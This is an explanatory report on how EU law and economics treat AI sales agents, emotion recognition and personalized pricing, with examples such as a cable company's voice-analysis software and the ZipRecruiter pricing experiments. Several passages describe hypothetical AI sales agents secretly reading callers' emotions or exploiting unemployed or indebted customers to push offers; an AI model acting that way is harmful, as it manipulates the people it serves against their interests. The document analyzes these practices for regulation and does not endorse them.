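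Two contrasting examples in paragraph 129 closely resemble the cable call. In the first, a system analyzes customers' emotions with their knowledge to improve the service, and the Commission calls this persuasion. In the second, an advertising system secretly infers emotions to offer higher-priced products when the user is most likely to buy, and the Commission calls this manipulation to the detriment of consumers.

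The cable company's software would resemble the second example if the company kept it secret and used it to time expensive offers. In the call, however, the software responded to the customer's silence by suggesting a cheaper package, which makes the comparison less damning. A program could use the same voice analysis to find the cheapest package a customer wants or to detect when she is most vulnerable.

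These paragraphs emphasize secrecy, as Susser and colleagues do when they define manipulation as hidden influence. But paragraph 68 also covers techniques that people recognize and still cannot resist, which is closer to Klenk's view that an obvious ploy can be manipulative. A company therefore cannot count on a notice to keep it within the rules, although a notice would certainly help.

Under the guidelines, many practices are also neither persuasion nor prohibited manipulation. Few advertisers explain the objectives and workings of their targeting systems, so much ordinary online advertising would fail the Commission's description of persuasion if regulators applied it literally. Most of that advertising remains legal under Article 5 because a regulator must also prove the other conditions. Even the system in paragraph 129 that secretly reads emotions is illegal under Article 5 only if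 it is likely to cause significant harm.

### Small losses and significant harm

Suppose the cable company's AI sales agent uses hidden voice analysis to sell a €5-a-month upgrade to a million people who would otherwise have refused it. If they all keep it for a year, each loses €60 and the group loses €60 million. Whether this counts as "significant harm" depends on whether a regulator is allowed to add up the individual losses.

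The Act does not define "significant harm". The European Commission's guidelines include financial harm but say in paragraph 91 that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case." A loss of €60 would probably not meet that standard for most people. The Commission adds in paragraph 92 that short-term and reversible effects may count for less, which could apply to a cable upgrade because the customer can cancel it.

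There are good reasons to count the total harm across everyone affected. The law is aimed at software that can repeat the same trick a million times, so ignoring the total would be odd. Article 5(1)(a) refers to significant harm to a "group of persons", paragraph 92 treats the number of people affected as relevant, and paragraph 93 calls for attention to indirect and systemic effects.

The reply is weaker than it appears, because harm to a group need not mean the sum of many small losses. The Commission's example in paragraph 90 is a deepfake of a real person that also harms others of the same ethnic origin or gender. Scale could likewise make an already significant injury worse without making a trivial one significant. Paragraph 91 and the Commission's advice to read the prohibitions narrowly support this interpretation. The Act can defensibly be read to allow adding up small losses, but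 a regulator that relied on that reading would be taking a substantial legal risk.

On this point the European ban is narrower than American unfairness law, which can treat a small loss to each of many people as a substantial injury. EU consumer law also has no threshold of significant harm, as the Commission notes in paragraph 136. The cable upgrade would therefore be easier to challenge under the 2005 directive than under the AI Act, even though the AI Act explicitly mentions manipulation.

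Repeated losses to the same person can amount to significant harm, because paragraph 92 includes cumulative effects and reversible harm can count if it occurs frequently. Suppose a betting site shows visitors a pop-up as they move to close the tab. If the pop-up leads one person to lose an extra €20 a night, five nights a week, that person loses an extra €5,200 in a year. A regulator could call that significant without adding up anyone else's losses.

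Under paragraph 94, an authority also asks whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took appropriate steps to prevent it. Problems in a customer's life that the company could neither foresee nor control do not count against it. For the betting site, the relevant evidence would include its records of who kept coming back after the pop-up.

### Exploiting age, disability or economic situation

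Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a "specific social or economic situation". A regulator must show that the system exploited such a vulnerability, that this had the objective or effect of materially distorting the person's behavior, and that it caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

A system can violate Article 5(1)(b) without using a hidden or deceptive technique. The regulator also does not have to prove that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the vulnerabilities already reduce this ability, as the European Commission explains in paragraph 113. A truthful, openly personalized advertisement can therefore violate Article 5(1)(b), which makes this the part of the Act closest to the second view.

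The provision's main limit is that it protects only the listed groups. In paragraph 109, the Commission says that an economic situation can be temporary, and mentions unemployment and excessive debt, so a caller who has just lost her job may qualify. Loneliness is not covered because anyone can experience it, and the same reasoning seems to exclude a shopper who is tired after midnight. A bereaved traveler would probably be excluded too, although the proposed Digital Fairness Act would protect people who have suffered a serious misfortune. If a company exploits a weakness outside the list, the regulator has to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which has more conditions.

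The harm must still be significant. If an AI sales agent learns that a caller is unemployed and uses her anxiety to sell her a slightly larger cable package, Article 5(1)(b) probably does not apply. It might apply if the agent sold her an expensive loan she could not repay. In paragraph 110, the European Commission gives a similar example of an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes. In paragraph 117, it also mentions AI-enabled insurance pricing that charges people on lower incomes more for the same coverage, which would not become affordable if customers were told that an algorithm set the price.

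As the postcode example shows, the prohibition can cover targeting by proxy, but the proxy must be closely tied to the vulnerability. Under paragraph 111, the prohibition does not cover targeting based on broad characteristics such as phone brand, city size or frequency of travel. These may reflect income, but they do not identify people in a specific vulnerable situation. A model that combined dozens of such weak signals could identify poor customers quite accurately, and the guidelines do not settle how an authority should treat it.

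The Commission does not automatically treat an algorithm that disadvantages poorer people by accident as exploiting them. It takes a different view if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is reasonably likely, but does nothing to correct it. This gives companies some reason not to investigate, as the "reasonable certainty" threshold in the Digital Fairness Act would. The incentive is weaker here because the prohibition also covers a system's effects and the Commission considers what a company could reasonably have foreseen. A lender that never checked who was taking its worst loans would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

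### Emotion recognition in one call center

The Act's rules on emotion recognition start with whether a system uses biometric data, and where and on whom a company uses it, rather than with harm. For example, the cable company's software might monitor both sides of a call and also run the company's text chat.

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In paragraph 254, the European Commission cites the example of a call center that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, such as anger. This is illegal regardless of how it affects the workers. The special rule exists because of the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

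The exceptions are narrow. An employer cannot use the safety exception to monitor general stress levels or look for burnout. The Commission allows emotion recognition for an individual worker's training if the results do not reach the people responsible for personnel decisions and cannot affect assessment or promotion. A manager who used voice-based emotion scores to grade workers would break the law.

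If the same software analyzes the customer's voice, Article 5(1)(f) does not apply. Paragraph 254 specifically permits a call center to track customers' anger or impatience, for example to help workers cope with angry callers. But the system is then *high-risk*, which means the Act allows it on the market subject to extra duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, confirm this with another example, call-center software that evaluates tone, pitch and volume to gauge customers' satisfaction or decide when to transfer them to a human. The classification applies whether or not the software is meant to identify the caller.

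The draft's example concerns customer service, but the definition also covers intentions, so it applies to the cable company's sales software too. Calling the result an attitude would not exempt the vendor, because the European Commission says in the draft that such relabeling does not avoid the rule.

Software that detects a raised voice or a whisper does not count as emotion recognition under the Act unless it uses the sound to infer emotions. A prompt to a worker such as "you are speaking quickly" would therefore probably be legal, but "you sound irritated" would fall under the workplace ban.

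Under paragraph 251 of the 2025 guidelines, inferring emotions from what someone has written does not use biometric data. If a customer types that she is desperate and has lost her job, an AI sales agent can act on her distress without being an emotion recognition system. But the European Commission counts keystroke patterns as biometric, so the law regulates inferences from her typing rhythm more strictly than inferences from her words, even though the rhythm is weaker evidence of distress. Software that uses only the words in a call transcript is probably outside the definition for the same reason as written text, although the guidelines do not cover that case directly.

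The Act's definition of emotion recognition also leaves out fatigue. The preamble excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, and its example is systems that keep drivers awake. The exclusion makes sense for drivers, but its wording is not limited to safety. If a sales program detected exhaustion in a caller's voice and chose that moment for the pitch, the company using it could argue that the program had inferred no emotion or intention. That argument would fail if the program also inferred from her tiredness that she was ready to agree.

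| What the company's software does | Status under the emotion recognition rules |
|---|---|
| Infers a worker's emotions from her voice | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Infers a customer's emotions or intentions from her voice | High-risk, and the company must tell her |
| Infers a customer's emotions from her typing rhythm | High-risk, and the company must tell her |
| Infers a customer's emotions from the words she types | Not emotion recognition |
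| Detects only that a customer is tired | Not emotion recognition |

One practical difficulty is that a tool on a call picks up both people's voices. In paragraph 270, the Commission accepts that systems such as crowd monitoring at a stadium may detect some employees' emotions by accident, as long as they are not designed to do so and the deployer has safeguards. A call center could ask for the same treatment, but it is usually easier to analyze only the customer's side of the recording.

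### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties for customer emotion recognition were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, less than a week before the old deadline. The legislators said they postponed the duties because late technical standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

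The duty to tell people about emotion recognition has applied since August 2, 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. For the first sixteen months, a company must tell callers that software is inferring their emotions, but the Act's high-risk rules do not yet require the vendor to show that the software is accurate enough for its purpose. The scientific evidence on whether such software can be accurate is disputed.

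Once the postponed duties apply, a vendor will have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, test its accuracy, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The cable company will have to monitor the system in use and retain the logs it controls. Those logs could make it easier to prove cases about software that treats each customer differently.

Some systems may never have to meet the high-risk duties. Under the amended Article 111, those duties apply to a system on the market before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and keep later changes small. How long they can avoid the duties this way will depend on what authorities count as a significant change, which is hard to decide for software that vendors retrain regularly. The exemption does not cover Article 5 or the duty to notify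 callers.

The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans took effect on December 2, 2026, and do not directly affect sales.

### What callers and chat users must be told

Article 50(3) requires the deployer, here the cable company, to tell people when it uses emotion recognition on them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 20, 2026) explain what this duty involves.

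The company must give the customer the information no later than her first exposure to the system, in a form she can easily notice and understand. A line in rarely read terms of use is not enough. The company may give the notice in writing, by an icon or orally, so it could be a sentence at the start of a phone call. Under paragraph 100, the duty also applies to software that analyzes recordings afterward. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small businesses.

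According to paragraph 105, the Act does not require the notice to explain why the company is using the system. The cable company could tell callers that software analyzes their voices for emotions without adding that it uses the results to decide when to make an offer. Many callers would probably assume the purpose was better service. Data protection law requires companies to disclose their purposes, but a company can do so in a longer privacy notice that the caller may never open.

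The short notice does not match the European Commission's account of persuasion. A caller who hears it knows that the company is reading her emotions, so the practice is no longer wholly hidden. She still does not know the system's objective, which the Commission, in its 2025 guidelines, expects a persuader to explain. The Commission also notes in paragraph 110 that giving the notice does not make the practice lawful, so a company that did only the minimum could still face a case under Article 5.

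Separately, Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. In paragraph 45, the European Commission would limit this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. For an AI sales agent on a retailer's website, disclosure is the safe course. Calling the agent an "assistant" or stating generally that the website's services use AI is too vague. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or conversations in which the user may be in distress.

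In paragraph 31, the Commission says that AI agents that can make bookings, negotiate or buy things should also disclose on whose behalf they act. This would help a shopper find out whether an agent works for her or for the store. The legal basis for this addition is less secure than for the rest, because Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. A provider could therefore challenge it.

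Article 50(1) does not apply when a human worker reads out the software's suggestions, because the customer is not interacting directly with the AI. Paragraph 30 mentions customer-service representatives who use AI tools to help them communicate. So if the cable company's software analyzed only the words in the call, the customer would probably have no right under Article 50 to know about it. In a text chat, involving a worker only as a formality would not exempt the company, because the exclusion covers AI replies only if a human has properly reviewed and sent them.

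### What data protection law adds

Data protection authorities could act against hidden emotion analysis before these duties applied. In 2022, Hungary's authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000. The bank had used AI to analyze recordings of customer-service calls for signs of the callers' emotional state, and used the results to help decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. It had not properly told callers about the voice analysis, so they had no real chance to object. The bank argued that it had a legitimate interest in improving its service and preventing complaints, but the authority found that the bank had not adequately weighed that interest against the callers' rights.

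The case is a useful comparison with Article 5 because the bank's aim was fairly benign. A dissatisfied caller might be glad to hear from the bank, and it would be hard to argue that a return call had caused her significant harm. The authority did not have to show harm under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires a company to have a lawful reason for processing personal data and to explain what it is doing.

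The GDPR also gives people an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including related profiling. A customer who objects does not have to show that the marketing is manipulative or effective. This right could be a more practical protection against a personalized sales pitch than the AI Act's ban, but only for people who know about the profiling.

The AI Act and the GDPR define biometric data differently. The AI Act includes a voice recording's measurable features even if nobody can use them to identify the speaker. The GDPR covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, as the European Commission points out in a footnote. A voice tool can therefore be an emotion recognition system under the AI Act without triggering the GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data. The GDPR's general rules, which Budapest Bank was found to have broken,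 still apply.

The Dutch data protection authority returned to emotion recognition in a July 2025 report on AI and algorithms, which covered its use in customer service, wearable devices and language models. The authority questioned the assumptions behind the technology and warned that people do not always know when companies are using it. The notices required by Article 50(3), which took effect a year later, are supposed to fix that lack of awareness. A survey of call centers could show whether callers now hear them.

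### No known Article 5 case yet

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have publicly applied Article 5 to a commercial system. The Commission's examples are therefore still predictions about how the law will work, and companies have no decision showing what counts as significant harm from a sale.

The prohibitions are less than two years old, and member states had until August 2, 2025, to designate the authorities that enforce them. Authorities can also often act against the same conduct under consumer and data protection law, which is easier because they do not have to prove significant harm. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that companies are complying or that the ban is useless.

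Anyone can complain to a national authority, which can also begin an investigation itself. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, new powers over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises, demand explanations of how a system works and order a company to preserve its data. An authority would be much more likely to win a first case against a system that steers people in debt toward ruinous loans than against one that sells cable upgrades.

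## Third view: effects are modest and broad rules cost more than they save

People who hold this view doubt that sales software influences buyers much, and they expect broad rules to remove useful offers along with harmful ones. Most are economists or work for trade associations. One of the most outspoken is Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, who wrote CCIA's *Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026). Some officials have also been skeptical, including Ferguson in his dissent from the FTC's surveillance pricing study.

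### Relevant offers and saved time

A search for "boots" in a large online store can return thousands of products. If the store knows that a shopper hikes and which size she wears, it can put suitable boots on the first page and save her time. The European Commission, in its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act, acknowledges digital technology's "indisputable benefits in choice and efficiency". Wagener adds that a personal discount can persuade someone to buy who would not have bought at the standard price, which benefits both sides.

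The time savings are plausible, but higher sales would not prove them, because a store that ranked boots by its own profit might also sell more. A store could measure the benefit by showing some randomly chosen shoppers an unpersonalized page, then comparing how long each group took to choose and how many boots each group returned.

This benefit is a weak argument against rules on manipulation. A store needs to know a shopper's tastes to find boots she will like, but the online shop's midnight timer worked by reaching people who were tired. A law could ban the timer and leave the search results alone. Supporters of the third view can answer that the same data often serve both purposes, so a company worried about fines might give up both.

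### Advertising effects that large trials struggle to detect

If software gave companies control over buyers, advertisers should be able to see the results in their sales. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 field experiments in which major US retailers and brokerages spent a total of $2.8 million on online ads. Most reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser that estimated a 25 percent profit might be unable to rule out a 25 percent loss or a 75 percent profit.

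An earlier draft, Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), uses a typical campaign to illustrate the problem. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and half of each dollar of sales is gross profit. To earn a 25 percent return, the retailer needs the ads to raise sales by 35 cents per person. People spend $7 on average during the campaign, but because purchases are rare and large, the standard deviation is $75.

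With N people in each of two groups, one that sees the ads and one that does not, the usual test statistic is

t = √(N/2) × (difference in average sales ÷ standard deviation).

If 2 million people are split evenly, the t-statistic is √500,000 × (0.35 ÷ 75), or about 3.3, which is usually enough to distinguish a successful campaign from one that did nothing. With 200,000 people, t is about 1, and the retailer would miss the effect about three times in four.

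Advertisers that skip the experiment can easily overestimate an ad's effect. An ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 on each extra sale breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. Suppose the company shows it to people who were already one percentage point more likely to buy than everyone else. That difference is 60 times the break-even effect, so simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would make an ad with no effect look highly profitable.

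These results are a good reason to distrust vendors' claims. They also make it harder to believe that an ordinary retailer, which may not know whether an entire campaign worked, knows when each customer is most vulnerable.

But an effect can be hard to detect without being small. The 35 cents in the example is a 5 percent increase in sales. An ad that persuades only one viewer in 6,000 to buy produces 1,000 extra sales if 6 million people see it, and those sales can be profitable.

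An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Ads that raise sales by an average of 35 cents per person might lead everyone to spend 35 cents more, or one person in 200 to spend $70 more. If the company or a regulator could identify the affected people in advance, and their spending varied as much as everyone else's, a test on 50 of them would be as conclusive as a test on 2 million people from the general population. An overall trial is therefore poor evidence about a group such as people in debt, unless someone analyzes that group's results separately.

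The trials also involved display ads, which cost pennies per person and are much weaker than a conversation. In the earlier example, calls raised the purchase rate among customers like Ben from 8 to 15 percent, a difference that a trial with 2,000 such customers would easily detect. Lewis and Rao expected the need for huge experiments to favor huge firms. If they are right, doubts about what an ordinary retailer can learn apply less to the largest platforms.

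### Personalized prices at ZipRecruiter

The best evidence for the third view on prices comes from *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022), which reports two experiments with the recruiting website ZipRecruiter. The customers were businesses, mostly with fewer than 50 employees, that wanted to advertise jobs. ZipRecruiter charged them $99 a month. In the first experiment, it offered 7,867 potential customers one of ten randomly chosen prices between $19 and $399.

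Dubé and Misra used the results to estimate how each type of business would respond to a price. They based the estimates on 133 variables drawn from the businesses' registration answers, such as their location, the kind of job and the benefits on offer. They then calculated the most profitable single price and the most profitable price for each customer. ZipRecruiter's managers did not want to charge more than $499, so Dubé and Misra also calculated personalized prices with that cap.

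| Pricing | Monthly price | Predicted share who buy | Predicted revenue per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | $99 | 25% | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 |
| Personalized | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 |
| Personalized, with cap | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 |

Serving another customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so extra revenue is nearly all profit. The best single price, $327, would raise profit by 55 percent over the original price. Personalizing prices would add another 19 percent, or 8 percent with the cap, and 63 percent of customers would pay less than $327.

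A second experiment tested the predictions on new customers. ZipRecruiter earned $41.59 per potential customer from capped personalized prices and $37.79 from a single price of $249. The $3.80 gain was close to the prediction but fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

CCIA's article says that most customers would pay less but does not mention that customers as a whole would lose. Economists measure customers' gains by *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a customer would pay and what she pays. Dubé and Misra estimate that personalization would reduce it by 25 percent, from about $95 to $71 per potential customer, because the minority who paid more would lose more than the majority gained. The size of this loss is uncertain because about a quarter of the personalized prices were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, and the model had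 to extrapolate. With the $499 cap, the estimated loss was only 2 percent.

The balance of gains and losses also depends on whose gains matter most. Smaller businesses tended to get the lower prices, and if a policymaker gives enough extra weight to customers who get little from the service, the gains from personalization can outweigh the losses.

The comparison with $327 is open to question. Every personalized price was higher than the original $99, so a customer who had seen the old price would doubt that she was benefiting. Dubé and Misra defend the comparison by arguing that ZipRecruiter would eventually have discovered it was charging too little. That seems reasonable, since the company raised its price to $249 soon after the first experiment. It also means the largest increase came from testing prices on random customers, which would remain legal under a rule that covered only personalized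 pricing.

The results might not hold if customers were told how their prices were set. The prices depended on businesses answering the registration questions truthfully, and Dubé and Misra thought businesses would keep doing so partly because most would never learn that prices differed. Customers who were told which answers raised the price would have a reason to change them, although false answers would also make ZipRecruiter worse at finding suitable applicants.

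### When only some sellers can personalize

ZipRecruiter's managers did not expect rivals to respond to its prices, but competition can change who benefits. In The Sling, the economics writers Gavin Sicard and Hal Singer argue that a shopper who would pay at most $2.65 for eggs gains nothing if the store charges her exactly that. Wagener of CCIA replies that stores can only guess at her limit and have reason to guess low. If eggs cost the store $2.50 and she would pay $3.00, charging $2.90 loses the store 10 cents of profit, while charging $3.10 loses the sale and the whole 50-cent profit. A competitor can also undercut a store that charges too much.

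In *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, Rhodes and Zhou (2024) use a mathematical model to examine when personalized pricing helps shoppers and when it hurts them. Suppose two stores can both supply eggs for $2.50 and normally charge everyone $2.80. If both can personalize prices, each will offer eggs at cost to the other's customers. A shopper who likes both stores equally then pays $2.50, but one who would pay 60 cents extra to use her favorite store can end up paying $3.10. Shoppers as a whole gain if nearly everyone buys and weak store preferences are more common than strong ones.

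The result can reverse when a single price keeps many people from buying. Some of these people value only one seller's product above its cost, so no competitor will try to win them, and a seller using personalized prices can charge each of them the most they will pay. In three of Rhodes and Zhou's two-seller examples, personalized pricing hurts consumers as a whole once single prices exclude about 18, 24 or 29 percent of them. In a fourth, it hurts them if single prices exclude anyone.

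Wagener cites the favorable result because nearly everyone buys groceries. But the result holds only if all sellers personalize, and many shops have far less data than Amazon. Rhodes and Zhou also consider markets in which some sellers must charge everyone the same price, while better-informed rivals see that price and then make personal offers. The informed sellers can lure away people who would have preferred the other product, and charge more to those who strongly prefer theirs. When nearly everyone buys, consumers can do worse under this arrangement than if every seller personalized or none did. Rhodes and Zhou conclude that stopping data-rich firms from personalizing, or making them share their data with competitors, can help consumers. The economic research that trade associations cite against regulation therefore also supports a narrow rule for dominant sellers.

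A law that removes a few kinds of data from pricing models could backfire. When Dubé and Misra simulated limits on the data that ZipRecruiter could use, some limits left customers worse off than full personalization did, although every version of personalized pricing was worse for them than the best single price. The FTC concludes from the limited research that personalized pricing probably raises profits, helps some customers at others' expense, and becomes less likely to help as it grows more sophisticated, but these simulations suggest that the last point is too simple.

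Wagener concludes that a ban on all personalized pricing would mostly prohibit discounts. That is a fair objection to a total ban, but neither the FTC's proposed policy nor Article 13 of the Digital Fairness Act would impose one.

### Industry's objections to the Digital Fairness Act

In March 2026, 34 business associations asked the European Commission to "pause and reset" its plans, according to *A Growing Stakeholder Divide on the DFA*. In a letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026), they warned of "legislative overlap, legal uncertainty and increased compliance costs". CCIA Europe (2025) had already urged the Commission to focus on enforcing and aligning existing rules.

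Vague rules can be hardest on sellers who try to obey them. A shop that truthfully tells customers only two pairs of boots are left may remove the message because its lawyer cannot say whether a court would call it manipulative, while a shop that invents the number may not ask a lawyer at all. DIGITALEUROPE similarly argues that duplicate requirements "only burden compliant businesses". DIHK, the German chambers of commerce, expects small and medium-sized companies to suffer most. A €50,000 legal review would cost a shop with €1 million in sales 5 percent of its revenue, but would cost a company with €10 billion in sales only 0.0005 percent.

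*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), published after the Commission's proposal, reports more specific complaints from CCIA Europe. Alexandre Roure, the group's head of policy, said the ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to turn on two-step login or check a security warning. If he has read the text correctly, this is a drafting mistake, but lawmakers could fix it by exempting security and privacy reminders.

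His colleague Albane Vannier called the new definition of vulnerable consumers "vague, dynamic, and subjective". CCIA Europe fears that companies would have to monitor people's behavior to find out who is vulnerable. Articles 12 and 13 partly address this concern, since neither requires traders to process extra data, but a cautious company might still start monitoring customers to protect itself under the act's broader test of vulnerability.

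CCIA Europe's complaint about overlapping authorities is stronger. The voice software in the cable call already falls under the AI Act, data protection law and consumer law, and the new act would add obligations. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also considers the twelve-month deadline short for redesigning so many websites.

The objection to vague wording is less consistent. In May 2025, DIGITALEUROPE praised existing consumer law as "principles based" and able to adapt without constant revision, but principles can adapt because their wording is broad. A defender of the objection could reply that courts have spent twenty years clarifying the old principles, while nobody knows how they will read the new ones. That would support precise lists of forbidden designs, which industry also opposes.

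Some of what companies call costs would be gains for their customers. The trade magazine GamesMarket reported an outcry from games companies because the proposal would heavily regulate free-to-play games, which earn money from in-game purchases. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, one provision would require sellers to show the real-money value of items priced in virtual currency that players buy. Displaying this should cost sellers little. If it greatly reduced sales, that would probably be because players had not realized how much they were spending, and the lost revenue should not count as a cost to society the way lawyers' fees do.

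Michael McGrath, the EU's consumer protection commissioner, has answered the broader complaint by insisting that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). His answer does not settle whether the act is worth its cost, and neither does CCIA Europe's statement, because it does not estimate the cost of compliance.

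### What evidence should change the view

The most direct test would be an experiment that compared individually tailored sales pitches with the best single pitch, then followed the buyers for several months. Holders of the third view should change their minds if tailoring caused people in financial difficulty to buy much more, and those people canceled, complained or fell into debt more often than similar people who got the single pitch, even if the average effect across all customers was small.

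Nine large companies still have to answer the FTC's questions about pricing. If their answers show that a few data-rich sellers personalize prices in markets where most people buy and smaller rivals cannot respond, economists who hold the third view would have a reason, based on Rhodes and Zhou's model, to favor restrictions. The companies' price tests could also help establish what they would have charged without personalizing prices, so the choice between a $99 and a $327 baseline would not have to rest on an assumption.

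Rules that companies already follow could provide evidence on costs. In the EU, for example, Amazon lets Prime members cancel in two clicks. If two-click cancellation did not lead to higher fees or fewer benefits there than in the United States before the American settlement, it would be harder to argue that a simple cancellation rule hurts honest sellers or their customers.

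## Can a system read a customer's state during a conversation?

The software in the cable call works as intended only if three separate claims are true: that it measures the customer's pause and vocal pitch correctly, that those signals reveal her state, such as hesitation or irritation, and that changing the offer in response makes her more likely to buy. A program could time her silence to the millisecond without showing whether she is unsure about the offer or looking for her glasses.

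Software can increase sales even when it misreads customers' feelings, so evidence that it reads emotions badly does not prove that it cannot influence people. Suppose customers who pause for two seconds often accept a cheaper package. A bandit algorithm with sales as its reward would learn to offer them that package, even if the software labeled them "hesitant" and most were only distracted.

Taking measurements is usually the easiest part of reading a customer's state, but it can fail on very short replies. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, studied follow-up calls that an AI voice agent made to eye patients. They took half-second windows, about the length of a one-word answer, from longer stretches of speech and computed 88 standard acoustic measurements on each. Windows from the same stretch should give similar values, but on a scale where 1 means perfect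 consistency, none of the measurements reached 0.7. A program that infers a customer's state from the sound of a one-word reply may therefore be using very noisy data.

### Scowls and anger

The best-known scientific challenge to emotion recognition concerns faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that they also express anger in many other ways and scowl for other reasons. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that angry people scowl about 25 percent of the time.

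Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers on video calls are angry, and 25 of them scowl. Suppose 5 percent of the other 900, or 45 people, also scowl, perhaps because they are concentrating. Software that detected scowls perfectly and treated them as anger would miss 75 of the angry customers, and 45 of the 70 people it flagged would not be angry. Barrett and colleagues concluded that what technology companies had built "detects facial movements, not emotional expressions".

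Later research supports both sides. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that even actors given detailed scenarios portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyzed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces evidently carry some information about feelings, but a pattern across 45,000 videos can be a poor guide to what one customer feels. Barrett and colleagues had already acknowledged that faces might be more informative when software also takes the context into account.

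### Acted speech and real calls

Most sales calls have no video, so the software relies on voices and words. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 88 papers on recognizing emotion from speech. The papers often cited practical uses such as mental health care or customer service calls, but 41 percent used IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. About three quarters studied anger and only 3 percent studied frustration, which call centers probably encounter more often than anger.

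Researchers use actors partly because companies rarely share recordings of their customers. *Enriching Speech Emotion Representations with Conversational Context* (2026) calls the shortage of real-life recordings a significant challenge, and one of the collections it uses instead is dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*.

Scores are much lower on natural speech. In a 2025 competition, teams sorted podcast clips into eight emotions. *ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reported the best published result, an average score of 44 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed emotions and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 12.5 percent. In the team's own tests, the system scored 63 percent on happiness and 51 percent on anger, but only 26 percent on fear and 23 percent on contempt. The system clearly does better than chance, but it would often mislead a salesperson who relied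 on it.

Michael and colleagues compared acted speech with real calls. They asked AI models whether each patient remark sounded frustrated, and checked the answers against human annotators' judgments. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of frustrated remarks a model catches and the share of other remarks it correctly labels as not frustrated, so guessing scores 50 percent. The best model working from audio scored 79 percent on acted speech and 71 percent on real calls. They had matched the acted clips to the calls for length, and degrading the clips to telephone quality made little difference.

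Short replies were the hardest. Patients used only one or two words in about 59 percent of their turns, compared with 13 percent in the full acted collection. In 30 calls, the annotators found 39 one-word replies that sounded frustrated. Each of the five models caught three or four of them. The models worked from transcripts, which don't show the tone of a word like "no".

Given the audio and an instruction to listen to how the patient spoke, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 frustrated replies. But it also flagged 77 of the 278 one-word replies that were not frustrated, so 77 of its 100 alarms were false. With a more general instruction, it caught only four. A newer Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught four even with the instruction to listen. A newer model may be worse at this task, so a vendor would have to test its system again after an upgrade.

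The recordings seem to contain more information than the models used. In the six calls that three people annotated, all three agreed on 75 percent of one-word replies, nearly as often as on long ones. The annotators could hear the surrounding conversation, which the models usually could not. Larger models might close the gap, since the study tested only three Google models and two small open ones. It covered medical calls, chosen partly because the patients seemed dissatisfied, so its error rates may not apply to sales calls.

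### What listeners hear and what speakers feel

These accuracy figures measure how closely software matches the judgments of human listeners, who may also be wrong about how the speaker feels. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on listeners' judgments of podcast speech, then tested the models on monologues by people who had rated their own feelings. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

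When an audio model estimated how calm or excited the speakers were, it scored 0.48 against listeners' judgments but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. Most models did better at estimating whether the speakers felt good or bad, scoring about 0.3 against the speakers' own ratings. This is discouraging for voice analysis in particular, because excitement comes across mainly in the voice, while good and bad feelings come across more in the words, which a transcript already contains.

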